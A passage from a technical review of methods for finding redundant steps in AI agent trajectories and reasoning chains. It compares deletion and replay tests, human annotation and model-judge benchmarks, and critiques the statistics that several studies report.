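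Similarly, if the researcher deletes step 3, the agent's review of its findings at step 6 still mentions that Lingle was a Republican, and the model can copy the answer from there. Under frozen deletion, every step in this run would therefore appear individually removable, including the two searches that produced the answer.

Zhai and colleagues applied frozen deletion to reasoning chains, alongside their truncation test. Across the four models, deleting one step turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 125 of 3,042 steps on GSM8K (4.1%) and 80 of 8,507 steps on MATH-500 (0.9%). For DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, none of the 698 deletions did so. They conclude that a model can do without more than 90% of its individual steps. But the closing restatement of the answer stayed in the chain, so deleting an earlier step could hardly change the result, even if the model had needed that step to reach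 the answer.

Frozen deletion is more informative when the environment enforces the dependencies between steps. *TrajEvolve* (2026), a training method for agents, uses it in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It removes one step from a successful run, replays the remaining actions and checks whether the task still succeeds. In one example, the agent must put a clean knife on a side table. Without the step that takes it to the countertop, the agent cannot pick up the knife, so it cannot clean or place it either, and the simulator returns "Nothing happens." A search engine, by contrast, returns results for a query about Lingle whether or not the agent had any way to learn her name.

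Replay prevents this leak because the agent has to write every later query from what remains. But the agent can take the deleted step again. If step 1 is deleted, the agent has only the question to work from, as it did at the start, so it will probably run the same search. The answer would then stay the same, and a test that compares only answers would call the search redundant. A replay test therefore has to block the deleted information or count the extra steps the agent takes to recover it.

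*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaced a step in a reasoning chain with a corrupted version, let the model continue several times and measured how often a chain that had succeeded now failed. On ten questions, pruning the low-scoring steps raised the average importance score of those that remained from 0.41 to 0.88. However, the test partly measures how well a model recovers from errors, because a false statement can ruin a chain even where the original step could have been omitted.

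The two forms of deletion correspond roughly to direct and total effects in causal analysis. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) measures a step's direct effect with the later steps held fixed, while its total effect includes what the step led the agent to do next. Mahale resamples steps instead of deleting them, on the grounds that a record with a step missing is unlike what the system normally encounters. The distinction matters especially for search agents, because an early result, such as Lingle's name, may be useful only because it makes a later query possible.

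### Steps that can go separately but not together

A stricter version of frozen deletion prevents the leak in the Hawaii run by counting a later query or thought only if the question or an earlier remaining result supplies the facts it uses. Suppose also that the agent has no prior knowledge of Hawaii's governors. Steps 1 and 2 are then each removable because they return the same passage, but deleting both leaves no source for Lingle's name. Steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 are each removable on their own, but deleting all of them would leave the agent without an answer.

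*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for harmful records in an agent's memory. When either of two records is enough to lower the agent's score by Δ, deleting only one doesn't change the score, so leave-one-out deletion gives both an effect of zero. The Shapley value averages a record's effect over every order in which the records could enter the context. Each record comes before the other in half of those orders, so each receives −Δ/2. The paper's method combines leave-one-out deletion with Shapley estimates. In tests on long dialogues, it restored the agent's performance in 82.3% of cases, 25.5 percentage points more than leave-one-out deletion alone.

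The same calculation would give steps 1 and 2 of the Hawaii run half the credit each for supplying Lingle's name. This divides the credit fairly, but it makes both searches appear useful when the agent needed only one. To find redundant steps, a researcher has to delete one step and then test the others without it.

Working forwards through the Hawaii run, sequential deletion removes step 1, keeps steps 2 and 3, and removes the rest. Working backwards, it removes steps 6, 5 and 4, keeps step 3, removes step 2 and keeps step 1. Both orders leave one search for each of the two hops, but they remove different duplicates. Step 2 was the redundant one, because the agent already had the passage when it ran that search.

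#### Minimal cores and their cost

*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) defines the minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves a model's answer. Finding it with certainty can require testing every subset of steps, which takes 2ᵀ tests for a chain of T steps. The paper's main method, greedy deletion, takes at most T(T + 1)/2. In each round, it tries removing each remaining step in turn, then deletes the least harmful one that leaves the answer unchanged, and repeats.

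| Steps in the run | Leave-one-out | Greedy deletion, at most | Every subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 21 | 64 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | about 1.07 billion |

Each test of a search agent under replay can involve several new searches, whereas a reasoning chain with its later steps frozen needs only one short forced answer per test.

Greedy deletion stops when no single step can be deleted without making the answer wrong, but the remaining set of steps may not be the smallest. Suppose one step converts prices from dollars to cents and a later step converts the total back. Deleting only one of them makes the answer wrong by a factor of 100, but deleting both would leave it correct.

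Chowdhury and Manocha tested four models on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. The models' reasoning chains averaged about ten steps. Greedy deletion removed 46% of the steps, and in 86% of cases the model gave the same answer from the shortened chain as from the full one. The removable share fell from 58% on easy questions to 34% on hard ones.

With about half the steps removed, the original answer stayed the same in 79% of cases with greedy deletion and 47% with random deletion. Ranking the steps once by their leave-one-out effects and deleting the lowest-ranked first kept the answer in 70% of cases. Retesting after each deletion therefore helped, but greedy deletion needed about four times as many tests as the one-time ranking.

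The size of the cores is less certain. Greedy deletion accepts a removal only if the answer stays the same, so the answer should have stayed the same in every case, not 86% of them. Chowdhury and Manocha do not explain the difference, which could arise if a model gives different answers when it is given the same shortened chain twice. Some of the cores they print also look too large. For the problem "If x + 5 = 12, what is 2x?", the core contains two of the four steps, although the models they tested could presumably answer with none. The study is good evidence that chains contain removable steps, but 46% may not accurately measure how many.

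Software engineers face a similar problem when they shrink a long input that makes a program fail. Their standard method, delta debugging, needs fewer tests because it tries to discard large blocks first. *SkillReducer* (2026), a method for shortening agents' instructions, describes delta debugging as relying on a monotone test, meaning that adding material to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Reasoning chains violate this condition when further reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct answer.

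*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) removes unnecessary edits by coding agents, using the order of events in a run to reduce the number of tests. It first tries to delete everything the agent changed between two rounds of testing, then whole files, then single edits. In one Linux kernel repair, the agent had changed 21 lines, but only three were needed. Across four agent systems, the method cut unnecessary edits by 17.9% to 32.9% and needed about half as much validation as delta debugging. Keeping the later edits frozen causes no leak here, because the tests depend on the code and not on how the agent came to write it.

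### Deleting documents from search results

The question about Hawaii's governor comes from *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026), which applied replay to search agents on a large scale. The study deleted individual documents from an agent's search results instead of whole steps, to test whether a document that helps a model answer a question by itself is also one the agent needs.

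Their agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It searched Wikipedia for at most four turns and was told never to repeat a query. Each query retrieved 50 paragraphs by keyword matching. A second model reranked them, and the agent saw the top ten, except for any it had already seen. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero.

They sampled 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions typically require facts from two Wikipedia articles. To avoid confusing poor retrieval with poor reasoning, they chose only questions for which the keyword search could find all the supporting articles. They dropped 74 runs that ended after one turn, since a document in those runs could not affect a later search. In the remaining runs, they removed one document at a time from the results of the turn in which the agent read it,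 left that turn's other results in place, and replayed the run from there. Doing this for every document the agent had read produced 23,322 comparisons.

#### The utility score

Each comparison has three parts, all of which are positive if the document helped:

- **Answer:** the original answer's F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer, minus the score after the deletion.
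- **Next query:** how highly the agent's next search ranked the gold evidence in the original run, minus the same measure after the deletion.
- **Effort:** the number of turns after the deletion, minus the original number.

The researchers rescaled each difference to run from 0 to 1 and added the three. The observed differences ranged from −1 to 1 for the answer, −1 to 1 for the next query and −2 to 3 for effort. A document whose deletion changes nothing therefore scores

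0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4

This is the zero-effect point. The whole score can also be written as

1.4 + (answer difference)/2 + (query difference)/2 + (effort difference)/5

Losing a completely correct answer adds 0.5 to a document's score, and needing one more turn adds 0.2. A document can therefore score above 1.4 without affecting the answer.

For comparison, the researchers measured each document's static usefulness, which is a model's F1 score when given the question and that document alone, minus its F1 score with no document. The correlation between static usefulness and the replay score was −0.026, so the two were almost unrelated. The researchers also divided the documents into four groups by whether each document improved the model's answer and whether its replay score was above 1.4.

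| Group | Improved the model's answer alone | Replay score above 1.4 | Observed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Yes | Yes | 1.12% | 1.22% |
| Redundant | Yes | No | 2.18% | 2.08% |
| Bridge | No | Yes | 35.72% | 35.63% |
| Useless | No | No | 60.98% | 61.07% |

A redundant document contains helpful evidence that the agent did not need, perhaps because it had already found the same fact. A bridge document appears to help the agent continue its search, though it does not help with the answer directly. The paper's main example is a passage that names Lingle as the 6th governor but does not mention her party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues decided in advance that their argument required bridge documents to make up at least 20% of the total, and the observed share was well above that.

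#### Why the bridge share is so large

The last column of the table gives the bridge share expected if the two measures were independent. Only 3.30% of documents had positive static usefulness, while 36.85% had a replay score above 1.4, so the expected share is (1 − 0.0330) × 0.3685, or 35.63%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues make the same calculation and warn that the bridge share mostly reflects the lack of correlation between the measures.

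The static measure could hardly have shown more, because the model failed on nearly every question with or without a document. Its average F1 score was 0.017 with one and 0.012 without. To check whether this weak model explained the result, the researchers replaced its scores with those from the keyword search and the reranker. They used only the 9,600 cases in which both rated a document as promising or both rated it as unpromising. The correlation was again close to zero. The bridge share was 27.16%, but about 27.05% would be expected under independence, so the second test also adds little beyond the lack of correlation.

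That lack of correlation may mean that static usefulness is a poor guide to what an agent needs, or that the replay score is too noisy for anything to predict.

### Real effects and replay noise

Several results suggest that noise is a serious problem. The median difference was zero for the answer, the next query and the effort, so the typical deletion changed none of them. The mean score was 1.391, slightly below the zero-effect point. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the answer and the next query but added 0.13 turns. The answer differences had a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so many deletions must have changed the answer, some for the better and others for the worse.

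The number of apparently helpful documents is also implausibly high. The 926 runs with more than one turn produced about 25 comparisons each, and about nine documents per run scored above 1.4. A question that requires two articles is unlikely to depend on nine documents, especially when some of them contain the same facts.

The paper does not report the obvious control, which is to replay the runs with nothing deleted. Any movement of the scores away from 1.4 would then measure the noise. The paper notes that a model at temperature zero is not perfectly reproducible, but says the noise should have little effect over tens of thousands of comparisons. That is reasonable for the average score, where positive and negative errors tend to cancel, but not for the share of documents above 1.4, because every error that pushes a neutral document over the threshold adds to the count.

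The replays may still have been nearly exact. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which presents a tool for finding the step that made an agent fail, reports that a local model reproduced its runs exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues kept their hardware fixed, which would have helped. But even a perfectly reproducible model can behave differently after an irrelevant passage is deleted, because the deletion changes the text it reads. A second control, deleting passages already known to be irrelevant, would show how often this happens.

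The agent can also find a deleted document again, because the study removed it from the results of only one turn and the paper describes no block on retrieving it later. In the original run, the agent would not see the same document twice, but a deleted document may still count as unseen. If the agent loses the passage about Lingle, rewords its query and finds the passage on the next turn, the deletion measures the effect of a delay rather than of losing the information. If nothing else changes, the passage scores 1.6. The four-turn limit makes such delays more serious, because an agent that loses a turn may have to guess.

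The Hawaii example also shows the opposite problem. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that without the passage naming Lingle, the agent would never learn whose party to look up. They later write that the agent had read at the first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. If these facts came from two passages in the same results, deleting the first passage would have left her name in the second. The first passage could then score 1.4 even though it contained a necessary fact.

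#### Names that lead to the next search

The researchers also examined how a document might redirect a search. They identified the people, places and other entities in the results and checked which ones appeared in the agent's next query. This analysis used the original runs, so replay noise does not affect its main result.

They compared two groups of entities: those that were more common in the gold evidence than in other results, and those that never appeared in the gold evidence. The agent carried 6.1% of the first group into its next query and 1.5% of the second, about four times as often. When they counted a match on any significant word in the name, the figures were 14.4% and 8.2%. The agent was therefore more likely to search for names associated with the right documents. But some of these names may already have been in the question, and the paper does not describe excluding them.

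The result does not show that bridge documents supplied the names. With a stricter threshold of 1.6 for the replay score, the agent carried 3.2% of the entities in bridge documents into its next query, compared with 4.5% of those in documents classed as useless. The researchers attribute the low figure to the many irrelevant names in bridge documents. But among entities associated with gold evidence, the rate was still lower for bridge documents (5.1%) than overall (6.1%). If bridge documents helped mainly by supplying the next search term, their rate should have been above average. The researchers consider this part of their explanation inconclusive.

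All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model with one search system. A stronger agent might recover more easily from a missing document, or supply the missing fact from its training.

### What a deletion can show about one step

Replay also makes it hard to judge a single step. The agent redoes everything after the deletion, so a change in the outcome may come from a later step. Shah found that even an irrelevant early step can appear important, because the rerun also redoes the later step that decided the outcome.

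Mahale gives the example of an imaginary agent that makes four yes-or-no choices. The first and third do not affect the result. The second, a retrieval, contributes half of the score, and the fourth contributes the other half by copying the retrieval's value 90% of the time. In a run that scored 1, redrawing the irrelevant first choice and everything after it lowers the expected score to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval has the same effect. Repeating the test would not distinguish the two choices, because their true averages are equal.

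A solution is to reuse the original run's random draws for the later steps. The irrelevant choice then has an effect of exactly zero, and the retrieval has an effect of −0.5. But in the one run in ten where the fourth choice reverses the retrieval's value instead of copying it, the retrieval's two contributions cancel, so its measured effect is also zero. A step can therefore affect later steps and still show no effect on the outcome.

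Researchers cannot always control the random draws. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 requests with the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different responses. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, because the server's calculations varied with the number of other requests it was handling. Mahale therefore recommends measuring how much unaltered replays vary and reporting only effects at least that large.

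Replaying each deletion several times can separate a consistent effect from an accident, but it requires much more computation. Ten replays for each deletion in the *Bridge Evidence* study would mean more than 233,000 reruns. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proposes a method for training agents that needs fewer replays. A model predicts the effect of every action, and the researchers replay only a random sample to correct the predictions. If a sampled action had a one-in-ten chance of selection, they multiply its prediction error by ten to account for the actions they did not replay. This correction makes the estimates accurate on average, but it does not make the estimate for any particular action reliable.

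The strongest evidence that an agent needed a step is that it repeatedly fails when the step is deleted but succeeds when rerun from the same point with the step left in. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the step may have been unnecessary, another step may have supplied the same information, or the agent may have found it again. Even if deleting the step reliably has no effect, that result applies only to deleting that one step while keeping the others in that run. It also doesn't establish that the agent should have skipped the step, because the agent didn't have this result when it chose the step.

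## Labelling redundant steps with human annotators and model judges

Deletion tests measure what happens when a step is removed. Another approach is to read the finished run and decide which steps it needed. A reader does not need a working copy of the search engine or booking system, and can consider why the agent took a step as well as what the step changed. But careful reading is slow, so researchers have also tried model judges, which are language models that label another model's steps. These are good at detecting that a run contains repetition, but have done badly at identifying the individual redundant steps.

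### How experts labelled 200 runs

RedundancyBench, a benchmark Hu and colleagues built for this task, contains 200 successful runs with more than 8,000 steps in total. The runs come from τ²-bench, in which an agent with a fixed set of tools helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The researchers collected 278 runs of Qwen-3.6-Plus on these tasks and discarded the failures. Because the fixed tools limited the kinds of redundancy that arose naturally, the researchers also inserted synthetic redundant steps to imitate unexpected events. Scores on the benchmark therefore cover both the agent's own redundant steps and the inserted ones, and the researchers do not report how many are synthetic.

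The labelling took three rounds. Software first flagged tool calls that matched an earlier call and its result, were missing from the benchmark's list of reference actions, or had error messages such as "Network timeout". Six experts on AI agents then corrected the flags, explained each correction and recorded how confident they were. In the third round, each expert reviewed some of another's labels. Serious disagreements led to discussion, revised guidelines and relabelling.

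The experts took about an hour to label each run because they had to follow dependencies across the whole record, which sometimes exceeded 60 steps. Even with written guidelines, they found many steps hard to classify. Hu and colleagues do not report how often two experts agreed before discussing a case, so the model judges' scores cannot be compared with a human score.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between human annotators on a related task. Two experts independently labelled each of 8,509 steps by agents that searched, used software tools or served customers. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts could see labels suggested by three models, which might have pushed them towards the same answers. To check, the researchers had a separate group label 100 runs without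 the suggestions, and these labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps.

### What the labels count as redundant

Hu and colleagues define a redundant step as one whose removal leaves a successful run successful. Their experts instead matched each tool call to one of the four categories in the guidelines: failed calls, exact duplicates, incorrect calls and exploratory calls. They did not remove any steps, and the labels conflict with the definition in several cases.

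Some labels overstate redundancy. If a step makes two tool calls and only one is necessary, the guidelines label the whole step redundant, although deleting it would also delete the necessary call. The guidelines also tell annotators to label a step redundant when they are unsure, and to record the uncertainty. This is a sensible way to flag cases for discussion, but steps that remain uncertain are still counted as redundant.

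The definition can also label too many steps redundant, for the same reason as frozen deletion. If a researcher deletes the step in which an agent looks up a reservation, a later cancellation still contains the reservation number and still works. The lookup is therefore redundant under the definition, but the guidelines give a similar lookup as an example of a necessary step. The definition also considers each step separately, although steps that can be removed one at a time may not be removable together.

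The guidelines widen the gap by requiring annotators to discard any run that succeeds without a step they consider necessary. The model may have seen the task in training, so this is a reasonable precaution against contaminated data, but such a run may also be evidence that the step was not necessary.

RedundancyBench counts exploration as waste even when the agent could not have known that it would find nothing useful. Fan and colleagues instead label a step +1 if it advances the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little. An unavoidable error from a valid web address gets 0, as does a restatement that adds nothing. Repeating a failed action without changing strategy gets −1. This separates bad luck from bad decisions, which RedundancyBench labels the same way.

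Applied to the Hawaii trajectory, the RedundancyBench guidelines would probably give the following labels.

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the 6th governor | Necessary | It supplies Lingle's name |
| 2. Same search, reworded | Uncertain | The query differs, so it is not a duplicate, but it may count as exploratory |
| 3. Search for Lingle's party | Necessary | It supplies the answer |
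| 4. Search for her climate bills | Uncertain | It checks a condition in the question |
| 5. Search for Abercrombie's party | Redundant | It is exploratory and does not contribute to the answer |
| 6. Final review in thought | None | The guidelines cover only tool calls |

The reworded search at step 2 is the clearest waste in the run, but it doesn't count as "duplicated" because that category requires identical arguments as well as identical output. Requiring identical arguments suits a booking system, where the same request usually has the same wording, better than a search engine, where an agent can word the same query in many ways. If annotators were unsure about steps 2 and 4, they would label both redundant under the default rule, even though step 2 repeats known information and step 4 could have exposed a mistake.

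### How the judges were tested

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judges, each in three set-ups. In the one-step set-up, the judge received the task and a single step. The window set-up added up to three steps on each side. In the whole-trajectory set-up, the judge received the full run and labelled every step in one response.

The trajectory-level score is the share of runs for which the judge correctly decides whether there is at least one redundant step. The step-level score measures whether it finds the right ones, using precision (the share of flagged steps that are redundant) and recall (the share of redundant steps that it flags). For each run, these combine into an F1 score:

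F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The step-level score is the average F1 over all runs.

Suppose the experts label steps 2 and 5 of the Hawaii run redundant and a judge flags steps 4 and 5. One of the judge's two flags is right, and it finds one of the two redundant steps, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A judge that flagged all five searches would have a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, giving it a higher F1 of 0.57 even though it didn't distinguish between any of the steps.

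Flagging every step as redundant could also do well on RedundancyBench. If a share s of the steps in every run is redundant, this strategy gives an F1 of 2s/(1 + s), so a share of about 14% would be enough to match the paper's headline score of 24.88%. Hu and colleagues report neither the share nor the strategy's score. Fan and colleagues' experts labelled 10.6% of steps neutral or incorrect in successful τ²-bench runs by other agents, so a share near 14% is plausible once synthetic steps are added.

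### Step-level results

The table gives the step-level scores as percentages. The last column is the plain mean of the three domain scores.

| Judge | Set-up | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Reported average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | One step | 3.41 | 5.93 | 12.97 | 4.25 | 7.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | Window | 18.65 | 7.94 | 46.31 | 15.08 | 24.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole trajectory | 21.03 | 8.03 | 57.31 | 16.69 | 28.79 |
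| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One step | 3.53 | 1.66 | 19.42 | 8.20 | 8.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Window | 19.31 | 9.22 | 46.12 | 24.88 | 24.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Whole trajectory | 19.10 | 5.83 | 43.72 | 22.88 | 22.88 |
| GPT-4o | One step | 9.72 | 4.62 | 20.18 | 11.50 | 11.51 |
| GPT-4o | Window | 18.67 | 8.07 | 34.74 | 20.49 | 20.49 |
| GPT-4o | Whole trajectory | 12.54 | 4.00 | 23.71 | 13.42 | 13.42 |

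The headline score of 24.88% is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result in the window set-up. The reported averages for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4o match their plain means, apart from rounding. GPT-5.4's reported averages are much lower than its plain means, and Hu and colleagues don't explain why. As a plain mean, GPT-5.4's whole-trajectory score is about 28.8%, the best in the study.

This correction weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that a moderate amount of context helps a judge but too much hurts it. GPT-4o did much worse with the whole trajectory than with the window, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly worse. GPT-5.4 did better with the whole trajectory in all three domains. Its trajectory-level average should also be about 71.8%, not 66.06%, which is slightly above its 70.88% with the window.

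The comparison also changes both the amount of context and the judge's task. In the whole-trajectory set-up, the judge has to label dozens of steps at once and list their positions correctly. GPT-4o may have done poorly because of that task rather than the length of the text. Giving a judge the whole trajectory but asking about one step at a time would separate the two explanations.

Even the plain mean may be the wrong average, because the formula for the step-level score averages over runs, so domains with more runs should count for more. The trajectory-level percentages are consistent with about 40 airline, 44 retail and 112 telecom runs. With those weights, GPT-5.4's whole-trajectory score would be about 39%, which is still low, but the change shows how much the overall score depends on the telecom runs.

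Every judge's F1 score on retail was below 10%, possibly because many retail runs contain no redundant steps. A single false alarm in such a run gives an F1 of zero. If the judge flags nothing, F1 is undefined, and the paper does not explain how it scores that case. GPT-5.4 in both set-ups with context and GPT-4o with the window had a trajectory-level score of exactly 43.18% on retail. They may have flagged something in every run, which would give this score if 43.18% of the runs contained a redundant step.

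False alarms also make the trajectory-level score hard to interpret. If a run has 20 necessary tool calls and a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. A judge may therefore score high only because it flags many steps and most runs contain some redundancy.

The judges' instructions may have contributed to these errors. The judge receives three short criteria instead of the full guidelines, along with an instruction to mark suspicious steps as redundant. In the one-step and window set-ups, the question is whether "this trajectory" contains redundant actions, although the judge is supposed to assess one step. A judge that noticed waste in a neighbouring step could reasonably answer yes. In the one-step set-up, the judge also cannot recognize a duplicate, because it cannot see the earlier call.

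Run length had no consistent effect on GPT-4o's scores. In the airline domain, its whole-trajectory score fell as runs grew longer, but its window and one-step scores did not follow the same pattern.

#### Showing judges the reference actions

τ²-bench comes with a list of reference actions for each task, which shows one way to complete it. Hu and colleagues gave these lists to GPT-4o for the airline runs. Its step-level score rose in every set-up.

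| Set-up | Without the list | With the list | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 9.72% | 22.92% | 13.20 points |
| Window | 18.67% | 20.92% | 2.25 points |
| Whole trajectory | 12.54% | 24.37% | 11.83 points |

With the list, even a judge that saw one step at a time did slightly better than one that saw the neighbouring steps. But the experiment was partly circular, because in the first round of labelling the software had flagged calls that were missing from the same list. The experts then reviewed these flags, but the judges still had access to one of the rules behind the labels. Even so, the judges' scores stayed below 25%, and most real tasks have no such list.

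### Counting extra hops

Annotators can also compare the reasoning steps a model took with the steps the question required. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) did this for six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on questions from HotpotQA and two similar benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The models were given 10 or 20 paragraphs with each question, rather than searching for them, and had to combine facts from several.

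The researchers counted a hop each time a model drew evidence from a new document, however much it took from that document. They compared the model's hops with the required ones and checked whether each was correct. They called extra hops trailing irrelevance if they came after the model had completed all the required hops, and early irrelevance if they came before or among them.

They reached these definitions by trial and error. At first they used four broad labels, but annotators could not reliably separate overthinking from reasoning that was long and wrong. Their next scheme had ten categories, some of which overlapped. Annotators agreed more once the researchers defined a hop precisely and moved repetition within a document to a separate overthinking label.

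Extra hops were the most common fault across all three benchmarks. They appeared in up to 70% of answers to questions that required an unstated inference, such as identifying someone's grandchild from two statements about parents. They were rare on questions that compared two clearly named items, such as the nationalities of two films' directors. On MuSiQue questions that required four hops, early irrelevance appeared in 73% of answers from the smallest Qwen model and 45% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

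The overthinking label applies when a model includes unnecessary detail from the right documents or checks the same fact more than twice. Depending on the model, it applied to 37–62% of MuSiQue answers and 12–41% of HotpotQA answers. Overthinking and wrong answers often occur together, and Yadav and colleagues argue from this that overthinking causes the errors. Difficult questions could also cause both, and the study does not separate these explanations.

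In the Hawaii trajectory, this method would count the search on Abercrombie as trailing irrelevance if that search opened a new document. The reworded search returned the same passage, so it would not add a hop, and it would count as overthinking only if the agent checked the fact a third time. This method can therefore miss the reworded search, as can the strict duplicate category in RedundancyBench, even though the search was wasted.

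### Labels for steps in a reasoning chain

Human labels give much lower estimates of redundancy in reasoning chains than truncation does. He, Li and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, 2025) had graduates in several subjects label 1,236 chains from early reasoning models, after GPT-4 had divided each chain into sections by subtask. The annotators considered a section useful if it could help lead to the right answer. On average, they judged 27% of sections not useful. In the truncation tests by Zhai and colleagues, the average share of redundant steps was at least 61% for every model and benchmark.

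The two figures measure different things. Zhai and colleagues point out that a step the model no longer needs may still have served a purpose. For example, an annotator may find a second derivation useful even though truncation counts it as redundant. The annotated set was also chosen to include many chains with errors, so some of the 27% must be mistaken steps, whereas Zhai and colleagues measured only chains with correct answers.

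Researchers can avoid disputed labels by adding redundant steps to a solution, so that they know where those steps are. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert such steps into correct mathematics solutions. On a scale where random guessing scores 50, people scored 80.2 and the best model, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 68.5. Process reward models, which rate the steps of a solution, averaged 50.5. Developers generally train these models to recognize correct steps, which does little to make them penalize steps that are correct but unnecessary. The models tested are now old, but the human score shows that even deliberately added redundancy is not always obvious.

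#### Labels that measure pruning

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, used model judges to measure the effect of training a model to write shorter chains. GPT-4o first divided each chain into steps. Three other models then labelled each step as one of the following:

- valid;
- faulty, if it contained an error;
- an invalid reflection, if it tried to review or correct the reasoning but failed to improve it;
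- redundant, if it repeated earlier work or added nothing useful.

The judges saw up to three steps before and after the step they were labelling. Each step received the majority label, except that a person decided cases where the judges strongly disagreed. The paper does not report how often the judges agreed with people, so the human review is not evidence that the labels decided by majority were accurate.

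ChainPrune shortens solutions without using these labels. It samples 16 solutions to each training problem and merges steps with similar meanings if doing so does not make the model less certain about the text. It then selects a correct solution with few steps and tokens, and trains the model to prefer it to longer or incorrect ones. Across five mathematics and coding benchmarks, this reduced tokens by 28.1% and steps by 26.8% on average without lowering accuracy overall. No experiment deleted the steps that the judges had labelled redundant, so it is unknown how much that would shorten the solutions.

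Counting both steps and tokens matters because a model can save tokens without reasoning more directly. The correct solution with the fewest tokens was also the one with the fewest steps in only about a third of the training problems. When Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the solution with the fewest tokens, its correct answers on MATH-500 used 25% fewer tokens, but their step count rose from 111 to 124.

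The judges compared the same model before and after ChainPrune training.

| MATH-500 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.4% | 93.0% | +0.6 points |
| Average tokens, all answers | 4,621 | 2,643 | −42.8% |
| Average steps, all answers | 146 | 72 | −50.7% |
| Faulty steps | 102 | 43 | −57.8% |
| Invalid reflections | 124 | 47 | −62.1% |
| Redundant steps | 132 | 45 | −65.9% |

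Part of the large fall in redundant steps is expected, because a chain with half as many steps should contain fewer redundant ones. Relative to the average number of steps, redundant steps fell by about 31% and faulty steps by about 15%. These figures are rough because the step counts are based on line breaks, whereas the judges used GPT-4o's divisions.

Pan and colleagues also do not explain what the judges' counts refer to. Before training, the counts for the three kinds of bad step add up to 358, more than the 146 steps in an average chain, so they cannot be averages per chain. If they are totals for all 500 problems, the judges found only about one redundant step in every four chains, which would be far below any other estimate for models of this kind. They may come from a smaller sample, but the paper does not give its size. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing models than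 for estimating how much of a chain is redundant.

### When model judges agree with people

Model judges do much better when asked whether a run contains unnecessary repetition than when asked which steps were redundant. *AgentRewardBench*, an earlier benchmark, has expert labels for whether a web agent repeated actions unnecessarily at any point in a run. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several judges on 292 of these runs and found F1 scores of 84% to 90%. One small judge, Kev-4B, scored the repetitive run higher in 93% of pairs containing one repetitive and one non-repetitive run, so it was not simply flagging every run. The judges saw the sequence of actions, in which a reader can usually spot a loop without knowing what the task required.

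Judges also do well when they can check their answer against a specific piece of text. *EG-GRPO* (2026), a training method for search agents, uses a judge to decide whether retrieved text supports a claim and which result first supported it. The judge agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time on the first question and 94% of the time on the second, but the comparison covered only 67 claims from ten runs. A judge like this could identify step 3 of the Hawaii run as the source of the answer, but could not determine whether the agent needed the check at step 4.

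Agreement varies much more when judges have to classify a whole line of reasoning. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini list a model's hops and then choose a category. It worked about 20 times as fast as people and agreed with them on 73.5% to 92.6% of the answers to 2WikiMultiHopQA, depending on which model had written them. But for most of the models, about 80% of these answers followed the required route correctly, so a judge that always chose that category would have agreed with people about 80% of the time. On the harder MuSiQue questions, agreement ranged from 46.6% to 78.3%.

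Clear definitions help model judges agree with human annotators. *BiasTrace* (2026), which studies the reasoning behind biased answers, refined its label definitions on a pilot set before testing a judge. The judge and the annotators then agreed well on labels including overthinking, with kappas of 0.64 to 0.84. The researchers dropped two other labels because agreement was poor.

Without a precise definition, people may not agree either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated the conciseness of legal reasoning from 1 to 5. They were within one point of each other in 91% of cases, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study attributes this to how little the ratings varied. The model judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.23 to 0.28. Claude Opus 4.7 was about half a point harsher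 than the annotators and DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost half a point more lenient, so the choice of judge could change a rating by nearly one point.

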